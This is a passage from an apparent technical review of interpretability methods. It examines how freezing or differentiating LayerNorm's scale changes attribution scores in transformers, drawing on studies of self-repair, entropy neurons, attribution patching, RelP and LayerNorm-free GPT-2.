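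Some evidence also suggests that strict conservation isn't what makes a method accurate. Arras and colleagues point out that AttnLRP's rule for the softmax doesn't conserve relevance. The AH-rule avoids this by sending no relevance through the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues compared the two approaches on LLaMA 2-7B by replacing tokens in order of their scores and measuring how the prediction changed. On Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and the version based on the AH-rule scored 7.85, where higher is better. Both treat normalization the same way, so the comparison isn't evidence for or against freezing the scale.

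*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al.) proves that AttnLRP's rules for products violate the requirement of implementation invariance, which freezing the scale also violates.

### The direct-contribution argument

The case for isolating a direct contribution is easier to make precise. Let $\sigma_0$ be the scale recorded on the original input, and consider the function

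$$F(x) = \gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma_0} + \beta.$$

At the original input, $F$ gives the same output as LayerNorm, and its exact gradient is the frozen-scale gradient. This is consistent with the earlier finding that frozen-scale slopes are not the gradient of any function, because that finding concerned a path along which the layer recomputes $\sigma$ at every point, while $F$ keeps $\sigma$ fixed.

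Since $F$ is linear apart from its bias, a component's score at this layer is exactly what it contributes to $F$. In the example, $\sigma_0$ corresponds to the length 5. Removing $c_2$ while still dividing by 5 leaves the output at 0.6, and removing $c_1$ lowers it to 0, which matches their frozen-scale scores of 0 for $c_2$ and 0.6 for $c_1$. A researcher can run this experiment on a real model by ablating a component and reusing the stored scales. The direct contribution can therefore be measured, but it is the effect of an intervention that holds $\sigma$ fixed.

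Treating every normalization scale in a deep model as a constant still leaves the softmax and the activation functions nonlinear. The resulting gradient is exact for the modified network, but it is only a first-order estimate of the effect of a full ablation in that network. Attribution graphs also fix the attention patterns and replace the MLPs, which makes the estimate exact for the effect of one feature on the next.

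The modified network still differs from the original, even for tiny changes, because fixing the scale preserves a normalization layer's value at the starting point but not its slope. If the residual stream grows by 1% without changing direction, the output of a real normalization layer stays the same, while the modified layer's output, leaving out the bias, grows by 1%. Ameisen and colleagues compare their replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which becomes less accurate further from its starting point. For normalization, this comparison overstates the replacement's accuracy, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches the slope as well as the value.

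Ameisen and colleagues state that matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms. They check their graphs by perturbing features in the original model, and report that the results generally agree qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations. These experiments test the transcoder, the fixed attention patterns and the fixed denominators together, so they cannot show how much error comes from normalization.

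Freezing a quantity can hide influences that act through it, as one example from Ameisen and colleagues illustrates. The model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", yet the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph leaves out. The graph would also miss an influence that acts through $\sigma$, because $\sigma$ is also frozen.

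Whether that omission is a fault depends on the question. Edin and colleagues say of attention that an analyst should estimate a joint effect if the intervention changes several interacting parts, and an individual effect otherwise. The same distinction matters for normalization, but a joint ablation does not generally keep $\sigma$ fixed, and removing many components can change it more than removing one. At the final normalization layer, the frozen scale gives the exact total effect if the removed components together supplied the metric's whole numerator, because nothing is left to rescale. If part of the numerator remains, the change in $\sigma$ rescales that part.

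The self-repair argument also assumes that the rescaling is a side effect that hides a component's importance, but for $c_2$ the rescaling is the whole effect.

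## Real effects that pass through the scale

In trained models, ablating an attention head usually lowers the normalization scale, which amplifies everything else and hides part of the head's contribution. Some neurons, by contrast, have almost no direct effect through the unembedding and change the output mainly by changing the scale.

### How much the final LayerNorm restores

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied what happens to the correct next token's logit when they ablate one head. They first calculate the head's direct effect, which is its output's contribution to that logit with $\sigma$ held at its original value. This is the frozen-scale score at the final normalization. They then replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text, a method called resample ablation, and rerun the model. Self-repair is the gap between the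 two changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3.

The study covers GPT-2 small, medium and large, three sizes of Pythia, and LLaMA-7B, with up to a million tokens of Pythia's training text per model. Most heads matter on few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda focus on the 2% of tokens where each head has its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers are partly repaired, but the amount varies greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeds the original effect. The repair comes partly from later heads and MLP neurons that change their outputs, and partly from the final normalization.

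For a head with no blocks after it, the change in the logit $\ell$ is

$$\Delta\ell = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\sigma'$ is the scale after the ablation. This is the earlier formula for removing a component, with its terms regrouped. The first term restores part of a positive logit whenever the scale falls. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, the scale fell on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% when the head's average output replaced the original, and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that component outputs tend to point the same way, especially where a head strongly predicts the correct token, so removing one shortens the stream.

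Even a small change in scale matters because it multiplies the whole logit. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation lowers the scale so that $\sigma/\sigma' = 1.02$. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate normalization's share of self-repair in real models by subtracting the changes in later heads' and MLPs' direct effects from the total self-repair and assigning the remainder to the final LayerNorm. On average, this remainder is about 30% of the ablated head's direct effect in many layers. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, but they calculate it as a share of the direct effect.

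The figure is only a rough guide. Direct effects near zero produce enormous ratios, so each token's value is limited to between 0% and 100% before averaging. This discards cases where normalization makes the loss worse, which raises the average. An average of 30% could also describe either a moderate repair on every token or a complete repair on three tokens in ten.

Baroni and colleagues isolated the scale more directly. They subtracted each head's output from GPT-2 small's final residual stream, normalized the result again, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the frozen-scale estimate. No other component could respond, so any difference came from $\sigma$. The average error was 49% of the average real change, with a confidence interval of 30% to 66%. (They call the renormalized change the "direct effect", while Rushing and Nanda use that name for the change with $\sigma$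 fixed.)

Both measurements depend on the logits' zero point. Adding 20 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but increases the compensation in the formula above, because $\ell$ is larger. Rushing and Nanda therefore shift the logits to average zero. A logit difference avoids the problem because the added constant cancels.

### The dispute over compensation

The full derivative subtracts a first-order estimate of this compensation from a component's score. If the head in the example makes up 2% of the stream's length, its score is $0.5 - 0.02\times 10 = 0.3$. This is close to the real loss of 0.31, whereas the frozen-scale score is 0.5.

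The subtraction is less accurate when a component points in a direction of its own. Let $p$ be its share of the stream's length, as before, and $q$ its squared length divided by the stream's. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, removing it gives

$$\left(\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\right)^2 = 1 - 2p + q, \qquad \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1 \approx p - \frac{q}{2}.$$

The full derivative uses $p$ and leaves out $q/2$. The omission hardly matters for a head aligned with many other components, where $q$ is much smaller than $p$. But if a component is orthogonal to everything else in the stream, $p = q$ and the full derivative overstates the compensation by a factor of two.

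Edin and colleagues object that the full derivative understates importance, which is true if importance means what the head wrote. But deleting the head and rerunning the model produces a loss of 0.31, which the frozen-scale score overstates by about 60%. The full derivative's lower score is therefore correct for a single ablation.

One can still argue for ignoring the compensation. Rushing and Nanda consider it a side effect of ablations that take the residual stream outside its usual range, and they recommend either freezing LayerNorm during the ablation or avoiding zero ablation. If LayerNorm is frozen, the frozen-scale gradient is the matching estimate. Rushing and Nanda also doubt that a repaired component has one "true effect".

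The division by $\sigma$ also affects ordinary inputs, without any ablation: a head that lengthens the stream shrinks every other component's contribution. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes a similar argument about self-repair, describing the opposition between components as a coupling that already exists in the intact model. An ablation may exaggerate the effect of such a coupling.

Compensation through the scale also differs from compensation by backup heads, which take over a task when the usual heads are missing. A lower $\sigma$ multiplies all the remaining contributions by the same factor. Ignoring bias terms, this cannot change how the candidate tokens rank, so it cannot restore a prediction that the ablation has overturned. If the correct token's logit is negative after the head is removed, a lower $\sigma$ makes it more negative.

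*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) separates the two experimentally. It ablates the GPT-2 small heads that normally copy the right name in the indirect object task, then looks for their backups among the remaining heads. It scores the search by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every backup ranks above every other head. Holding all LayerNorm scales at their original values raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983. Rescaling had therefore slightly obscured the backup signal, by increasing the effects of unrelated heads, rather than producing it.

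*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also treats the final normalization as a separate part of self-repair, alongside two kinds of response from later components. Ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of total repair, of which one component response supplied 0.51 and the other response and normalization together supplied 0.46. Repair also appeared in Pythia-410M when the heads stayed active but their weights were rounded to 4 bits, so repair as a whole does not require a full ablation.

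### Neurons that regulate confidence

For some neurons, the change in scale is the main effect. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the last MLP layer with large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. Increasing the activation of one such neuron raised the final LayerNorm scale sharply. The tokens' ranking stayed largely the same, but their probabilities became more even, so their entropy increased. The paper calls these entropy neurons and also reports one that lowers both the scale and the entropy.

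*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how a neuron can have large weights yet so little direct effect. The paper decomposes the unembedding matrix into directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix responds to each. In GPT-2 small, the response drops almost to zero for the last dozen or so of the 768 directions. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions, which form an effective null space. Their output lengthens the residual stream and increases $\sigma$, so every logit shrinks towards the average.

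To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replace a neuron's activation with its average value and measure the change in loss, the model's penalty for assigning a low probability to the actual next token. Let $L(x, \sigma)$ be the loss when the final normalization divides the centred stream $x$ by $\sigma$, and let $x^-$ be the stream after the ablation, with scale $\sigma^-$. The total and direct effects are

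$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|L(x,\sigma) - L(x^-,\sigma^-)\big|, \qquad \mathrm{DE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|L(x,\sigma) - L(x^-,\sigma)\big|,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. Both experiments make the same change to the neuron, but the second keeps the original scale. Since these are last-layer neurons, no other component can respond.

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it. Stolfo and colleagues use $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ as the share of the effect that passes through the scale. For entropy neurons, this share is about 80% in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Both effects are averages of absolute changes, so the share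 does not divide the total exactly. The direct effect can exceed the total if the direct change and the change through the scale oppose each other.

The strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is particularly active on repeated text, where the next token is easy to predict. When Stolfo and colleagues repeated a 100-token passage and stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average, the output entropy during the repetition fell by up to 70%. It fell by up to 20% on naturally occurring repetitions.

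Models without LayerNorm provide another test. Baroni and colleagues found the same three top entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 medium and in the version without LayerNorm. Ablating all three in the original lowered the entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%, while ablating them in the version without LayerNorm changed neither measurably. Fine-tuning alone does not explain this, since ablation still had an effect, though a smaller one, in a control model that kept LayerNorm. Without a variable scale, the neurons can affect the logits only through the direct path, so the result confirms that they have almost no effect through that path.

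These neurons don't fully explain confidence. Average entropy is 2.86 in the original GPT-2 medium and 2.53 in the version without LayerNorm, a larger drop than ablating the three neurons causes. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* lists the cause of this overconfidence as an open question. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weight statistics, in models before and after post-training, and concluded that they cannot explain the difference in confidence. But that comparison used weights, and the same neurons could still be active on different inputs.

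Nanda had left open whether models use normalization to compute something. Entropy neurons are evidence that they do, although the small change in loss suggests that this use contributes little to average performance.

### How a score can miss them

With the final scale frozen, a neuron's score is its contribution to the logits multiplied by the gradient of the metric. An entropy neuron adds either almost nothing to the logits or nearly the same amount to every logit, a shift that the softmax cancels. Its score is therefore close to zero whether the metric is a logit difference, a probability, the loss or the entropy itself.

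The full derivative adds the effect of rescaling. Ignoring bias terms, an entropy neuron with share $p$ of the stream's length has a score of approximately

$$-p\sum_v \ell_v\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \ell_v},$$

where the sum covers all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. For a logit difference, the sum is the difference itself, so the score is small whenever the two logits are close. For entropy, the sum is minus the variance of the logits under the model's own probabilities. The neuron's score is then $p$ times that variance, which is positive because a larger scale spreads the probabilities out.

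In a constructed example, "Mary" and "John" each have a logit of 5, and 1,000 other tokens have logits of 0. An entropy neuron's output accounts for 19% of the residual stream's squared length and is orthogonal to the rest, so removing it lowers $\sigma$ by 10%.

| Metric | Real change | Full derivative | Frozen scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit of "Mary" | +0.56 | +0.95 | 0 |
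| Probability of "Mary" | +5.6 points | +8.4 points | 0 |
| Entropy (nats) | −0.59 | −0.84 | 0 |

The probability of "Mary" rises from 11.4% to 17.0%, but the logit difference does not change, so neither gradient nor the real ablation shows the neuron's effect on this metric. If the difference were 3, the ablation would raise it to 3.33, which could easily look as if the neuron had favoured "John", although it has no preference between the names. A counterfactual prompt that only swaps the names can also make the neuron's effect hard to detect. If the model is equally confident on both prompts, the neuron's activation may barely change, leaving almost nothing to multiply by the gradient.

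In the other rows, the full derivative has the right sign but overstates the change, because it leaves out the $q/2$ term. It also misses the effect of replacing an inactive neuron's activation with a positive average when nothing else in the stream points along the neuron's output. The replacement increases $\sigma$, but $\sigma$ has zero slope in that direction when the neuron is inactive, so the full derivative predicts no change.

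### Choosing between the two effects

The score should include the scale term when the question covers how the model responds to a change, but not when it is only about what a component wrote. To find out which name a head promotes, an analyst should freeze the final scale, because the amplification of other components is not part of the head's output. To predict how deleting that head changes the logit, the analyst should keep the scale's derivative. With the scale frozen, an entropy neuron appears to promote almost no tokens, while keeping the derivative reveals its effect on confidence.

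Computing both gradients takes one extra backward pass. If a neuron in the last MLP layer has an entropy score near zero with the final scale frozen but a large score with the full derivative, it is a good candidate for an entropy neuron. An ablation can then confirm this.

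## Tests against patching one component at a time

The full-derivative and frozen-scale gradients both estimate the effect that activation patching measures. A direct test would patch many components one at a time and check which gradient's estimates are closer to the measured effects. None of the studies below reports this comparison with everything else unchanged. Some measure only the accuracy of the full derivative. Others freeze the scale but also change the gradient elsewhere, or remove the variable scale from the model. Their results still limit how much the choice of gradient can matter for a single component.

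### How accurate the full derivative already is

*When Attribution Patching Lies* has the widest set of measurements, covering five model families from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B. In the main sweep, the model completes a factual statement, and the counterfactual prompt has a random token at position 3. The metric is the log-probability of the correct next token. The attribution patching estimate uses the full derivative. The table gives the estimate's median error relative to activation patching, before and after the second-order correction described earlier.

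| Patched activation | Pythia-410M | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 4.1% → 1.1% | 5.1% → 1.3% |
| MLP neuron, after its activation function | 4.3% → 4.0% | not reported |
| MLP neuron, before its activation function | 35.2% → 11.7% | 32.8% → 12.1% |
| Whole residual vector | 45.4% → 13.6% | 42.1% → 14.2% |

The median error for heads is similar in two other models, at 5.4% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7.4% in Gemma-2-2B. These figures include the error from every nonlinearity downstream of the head, so freezing the scale could lower the median error by at most 4 to 7 percentage points on these prompts.

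For whole residual vectors, the error is about ten times as large. This fits Nanda's expectation that normalization causes little error for small patches and a lot for large ones. But a large patch also moves every later attention pattern and neuron further from its starting point, so comparing heads with residual vectors does not show which nonlinearity causes the error.

The two rows for neurons are more informative because the paths from the two patches to the output differ only in the activation function, which affects only the patch made before it. Passing through that function raises the median error from about 4% to 35%. The later normalization layers are on both paths, so they can't explain the difference.

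A smaller experiment in the same paper supports this reading. It patches 128 neurons before the activation function in the last layer of Pythia-410M, where only the activation function and the final normalization separate a neuron from the logits. The error is still 33.3% when the metric is a raw logit. It rises to 40.9% when the metric is the log-probability, because the final softmax adds curvature.

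*When Attribution Patching Lies* nevertheless attributes most of the error to the network downstream of the patched component. The argument is that the metric's curvature with respect to a neuron is 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's activation function and almost uncorrelated with it ($r = 0.04$). This comparison leaves out a factor. If $z$ is the neuron's input, $f$ its activation function and $m$ the metric as a function of the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

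$$\frac{d^2 m}{dz^2} = f''(z)\,m'(f(z)) + f'(z)^2\,m''(f(z)).$$

The activation function contributes $f''(z)$ multiplied by the slope $m'$, which differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron. So the correlation between $f''(z)$ alone and the left-hand side could be close to zero even if the first term made up nearly all of the curvature. The paper also tries $\tfrac12 f''(z)\delta^2$ as a correction and finds errors above 750%, but that formula also omits $m'$.

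### Small components and important ones

Learned features are usually smaller than heads, and the full derivative is even more accurate for them. *When Attribution Patching Lies* uses sparse autoencoders (networks trained to split an activation into many features, few of them active at once) to decompose GPT-2 small's residual stream at layers 5 and 9. On 50 prompts of the indirect object task, about 2,500 features per layer had a measurable effect. The attribution patching estimates correlated with the real effects at 0.9999 for layer 5 and 0.9996 for layer 9.

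Patching neurons in a larger model gave a similar result. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched all 14,336 neurons in each of three MLP layers of Gemma-2-9B, comparing methods on 30 prompts for each of three tasks. The absolute errors of ordinary attribution patching added up to 1.5% of the total absolute effect on the indirect object task, 1.8% on factual completion and 1.4% on subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses between verb forms such as "like" and "likes".

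Medians and totals over thousands of components barely reflect the few heads that matter most for a behaviour. The main measure in *When Attribution Patching Lies* is therefore the top-5 error, which is the average absolute error on the five heads with the largest real effects, divided by the range of real effects. Ordinary attribution patching has a top-5 error of 7% to 69% across fourteen combinations of model and task. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, its error is 18%.

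Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small has a real effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but attribution patching estimates it at 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The second-order correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Because the head is in an early layer, its effect depends on the attention patterns of later heads as well as on normalization, and the experiment doesn't separate these two influences.

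Comparing replacement activations could in principle help identify the source of the error. As noted earlier, component outputs that add up to the stream can't all be orthogonal to it, so normalization should cause larger errors when a patch sets a head to zero than when it swaps in the head's activation from another prompt. In GPT-2 small, on the indirect object task, the median error was 13.2% for zeros and 4.9% for activations from other prompts. The difference was much smaller in Gemma-2-2B on factual completion, at 19.2% and 17.0%. In Pythia-410M, on the indirect object task, it was reversed, with 9.4% for zeros and 13.3% for activations from other prompts. Either normalization is not the main source of error in all three models, or the other nonlinearities respond differently to the two replacements.

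### What correction and integration leave over

An analyst can keep the full derivative and correct for curvature instead of freezing anything. Splitting a patch into five equal steps and applying the second-order correction at each step reduces the top-5 error for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task from 18.1% to 3.0%. Integrated gradients with ten steps along a separate path for each head reduces it to 3.3%. In Llama-3.1-8B, where separate paths would take too much compute, the five-step correction reduces the error from 19.8% to 3.5%.

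A single correction step is less reliable. On the same task in Pythia-410M, it raises the error from 22% to 47%, because the patches are too large for a quadratic approximation. Five steps reduce the error to 18%.

All of these methods use the true derivatives of the metric, so they correct for every source of curvature, including normalization. Their success on GPT-2 small shows that curvature caused most of the error there, but not which layers the curvature came from.

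On other tasks, a large error remains that curvature does not easily explain:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual completion | 41.6% | 32.1% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, factual completion | 68.7% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

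With enough steps, integrated gradients on a separate path must equal the effect of the patch. But on the factual tasks, it agrees almost perfectly with the five-step correction and disagrees with the measured effects. More steps do not always help. On the indirect object task in Pythia-410M, going from 10 steps to 35 raises the top-5 error from 17.3% to 18.5%. The paper does not explain the remaining error. The estimates and the reference patches may differ in some detail of the set-up, or the metric may change too sharply along the path for either method to follow. Until someone finds the cause, these large top-5 errors are poor evidence about any particular nonlinearity, including normalization.

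### Errors with a shared sign

Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the errors of many neurons have the same sign on a single prompt. For Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the neurons in a layer had errors of the same sign in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task. An analyst can therefore patch a representative sample of 64 neurons and add their median error to the estimates for neurons that remain unmeasured. When a further 192 measurements were used to check the largest estimates, this correction reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates.

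Normalization could produce such a pattern, and neither gradient would detect it. Consider a patch at right angles to the final residual stream, with a squared length $q$ times that of the stream. Let $m_0$ be the metric before the patch, leaving out the bias term, and let $d$ be the patch's direct contribution at the original scale. The real change in the metric is

$$\Delta = \frac{m_0 + d}{\sqrt{1+q}} - m_0 \approx d - \tfrac12\,q\,m_0.$$

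The approximation assumes that $q$ is small and that $d$ is small compared with $m_0$. Both gradients predict $d$, since they agree on any patch orthogonal to the stream. Both omit the second term, which arises because adding an orthogonal vector always lengthens the stream. On a given prompt, this term has the same sign for every such patch. If the logit difference is 3 and the patch is a tenth as long as the stream, the term is −0.015. It would be much smaller for a single neuron, although the neuron's own effect may be tiny too.

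Zhang and colleagues do not trace the shared sign to a particular layer, but rounding explains part of it. Each effect is a difference from the same unpatched run, so a rounding error in that run's output shifts every effect equally. When they recomputed the final readout in double precision, the gain from the repair fell to between 10% and 23%. Repeating the patches with stored normalization scales would show whether the rest comes from $\sigma$.

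Averaging over prompts doesn't remove these errors. After each head's effect was averaged over 100 prompts in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the mean signed error was still 81% to 96% as large as the mean absolute error. Subtracting a bias learned from other prompts reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% on the indirect object task in Qwen2.5-7B. A bias measured on one set of components and prompts therefore does not always transfer to another.

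### An unclear test of GIM

*When Attribution Patching Lies* also compares attribution patching with Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), the method from Edin's group that combines a frozen scale with changes to the softmax and to products. GIM has a higher top-5 error than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, its error is 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. GIM also finds fewer of the heads with the largest real effects. On factual completion in Llama-3.1-8B, its top five heads include an average of 24% of the true top five, compared with 46% for attribution patching.

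On 20 factual prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM has a lower median error than attribution patching, at 2.6% against 4.4% for heads and 31.4% against 35.2% for neurons patched before their activation function. But on the same model and kind of task, GIM's top-5 error is higher, at 75% against 69%. The two measures can disagree because the median describes the typical head, which usually has a small effect, while the top-5 error covers only the largest effects.

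It is unclear whether this test froze the scale. According to the paper's appendix, the comparison follows GIM's public implementation, but the only change the appendix describes is to the backward pass through the softmax. Zhang and colleagues later describe GIM as correcting both softmax and normalization. Even if the test did freeze the scale, it also changed the softmax gradient, so judging the effect of freezing alone would require testing a version of GIM with only the normalization change.

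### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) freezes the scale. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with attribution patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts from the indirect object task with the two names swapped. They patched the residual stream and the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers, then calculated the Pearson correlation between each method's estimates and the real effects. The table shows the correlation for attribution patching before each arrow and for RelP after it.

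| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
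| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

RelP has the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where both methods do well. The largest gains are for MLP outputs and the residual stream, which include the largest patches. The gain for the residual stream is consistent with Kramár and colleagues' expectation that freezing would help with patches of the whole stream.

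However, correlation can be high even when the estimates are wrong. If every estimate were half the real effect, the correlation would still be 1. A few extreme values can also dominate it. In GPT-2 small, the heatmaps show that attribution patching disagrees strongly with the real effects at the first MLP layer, which Nanda described as an extension of the token embedding. A single badly estimated layer can lower the correlation across all MLP outputs, and correcting the estimates for that layer can restore it.

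RelP also changes more than normalization, though in these experiments it changed less than its general description suggests. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left the attention gradient unchanged. For GPT-2 and Pythia, they changed only the normalization layers and activation functions. For Qwen2 and Gemma2, they also halved the gradient through the products in gated MLPs.

RelP's change to activation functions is large enough to matter. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, which multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. RelP treats $\Phi(z)$ as a constant, so the slope becomes $\Phi(z)$. At $z = -1$, this slope is 0.16, while the ordinary slope has the opposite sign, at −0.08. RelP's slope is the function's average slope between $z$ and zero, so it is exact for a patch that moves the neuron's input to zero. For large patches, it may well be a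 better guide than the ordinary slope at $z$. As the neuron results above show, activation functions can cause far more error than everything after them.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues always apply the two changes together, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes. The last MLP layer would be a good place to separate their effects. Only the final normalization lies between that layer's output and the logits, so any difference there between RelP and attribution patching must come from the frozen scale. But each published correlation covers all layers together.

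### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues instead removed the variable scale from the model itself. In each LayerNorm of GPT-2, they replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they removed the layers one by one during fine-tuning and let the model recover after each removal. They started with the normalizations before the MLP blocks, then removed those in the attention blocks, treating the queries and keys separately from the values, and finished with the one before the unembedding. They also added a penalty to the loss that encouraged $\sigma$ to be similar at every token position.

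Removing LayerNorm took 300 fine-tuning steps for GPT-2 small and 800 for GPT-2 XL. On held-out web text similar to GPT-2's training data, the final loss was between 0.01 and 0.07 higher than for models fine-tuned in the same way with LayerNorm in place. GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm also had a very high loss on a few sequences from a broader collection of text, which raised its average loss there from 2.4 to 130 but barely changed the median.

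A model without LayerNorm has no $\sigma$ to differentiate, so the full derivative and the frozen-scale derivative are the same, and a head's direct effect on a logit is exactly linear. Baroni and colleagues confirmed this by subtracting each head's output from the final residual stream. The frozen-scale estimate had an average error of 49% in the original GPT-2 small, 58% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0% after LayerNorm removal. The 0% follows from the algebra, so it is mainly a check on the code. The other two errors show how much $\sigma$ matters for this kind of ablation.

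They then tested Nanda's claim that LayerNorm breaks attribution patching for the whole residual stream. Using 480 prompts from the indirect object task, they patched the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 small and compared the estimates with the real effects. Removing LayerNorm made the estimates slightly worse on average. The error was 0.026 higher per layer than in the control model with LayerNorm, with a standard deviation of 0.082 between layers, whereas it should have fallen if LayerNorm were the main problem. Baroni and colleagues repeated this conclusion at ICLR in 2026, where they listed whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia as an open question.

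This is the strongest evidence against Nanda's expectation, at least for this task. The remaining nonlinearities in attention and the MLPs are enough to produce errors of the same size without normalization. This also helps interpret the RelP results, which include the same model, task and type of patch. RelP froze the scale and changed the activation functions, which together raised the correlation for the residual stream from 0.75 to 0.97. If freezing the scale were responsible for most of that gain, removing LayerNorm should have helped too. The change to the activation functions therefore seems more important, although the studies used different prompts and measures of accuracy.

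The result may not hold for every patch. Swapping two names in a prompt leaves most of the text unchanged, so the two residual streams probably have similar lengths and directions at most positions, and normalization probably causes little error. Zero ablation is a much harder test. If an analyst zeroes the entire final residual stream, the full derivative misses the whole effect in the original model, while the estimate in the model without LayerNorm is exact.

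The 49% error for direct effects comes from freezing the scale $\sigma$ in a test that removes heads completely and measures a single logit. The test of attribution patching swaps activations between similar prompts, measures a logit difference, and uses the full derivative in the models with LayerNorm. The two results are compatible because $\sigma$ can matter a great deal for one intervention and very little for another in the same model.

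Removing LayerNorm also changes how the model works. In GPT-2 medium, the residual vector at the first token normally grows to a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times the typical length at other positions. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500. The attention and MLP blocks also now have to handle inputs whose size varies. As a result, their nonlinearities may cause larger errors, which could hide a benefit from removing the normalization error. The fine-tuned control rules out the effects of extra training but not this kind of adaptation.

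Freezing the scale in the backward pass of the original GPT-2 small, on the same 480 prompts, would avoid this problem. It would also show whether the choice matters at the layers where attribution patching is least accurate. The table summarizes what each existing test changed.

| Study | Ground truth | Treatment of the scale | Other changes made at once | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Attribution Patching Lies*, attribution patching | Patches of heads, neurons, layer outputs and residual vectors | Full derivative | None | Median error of 4–7% for heads and 42–45% for residual vectors |
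| *When Attribution Patching Lies*, GIM | Patches of heads and neurons | Unclear | Softmax gradient | Higher top-5 error on 12 of 13 tasks, but lower median error in Pythia-410M |
| Zhang and colleagues | Patches of neurons and heads | Full derivative | None before the repair | Total error of 1.4–1.8% for neurons in Gemma-2-9B, often with a shared sign |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Patches of layer outputs and the residual stream | Frozen | Activation functions, and gated products in Qwen2 and Gemma2 | Higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons |
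| Baroni and colleagues, direct effects | Subtraction of heads from the final residual stream | Fixed in the forward pass | Fine-tuning with an extra penalty | Error falls from 49% to 0% |
| Baroni and colleagues, attribution patching | Patches of the residual stream | Fixed in the forward pass | Fine-tuning with an extra penalty | No improvement |

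## Tests against ablating many components or tokens

Many evaluations of attribution methods remove parts cumulatively, in order of score, and measure how the output changes. Freezing the scale has mostly done better in these tests. However, the scores that do best here can differ from those that do best in the previous section's single-patch tests, because parts that compensate for each other can no longer do so once they are all removed.

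### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

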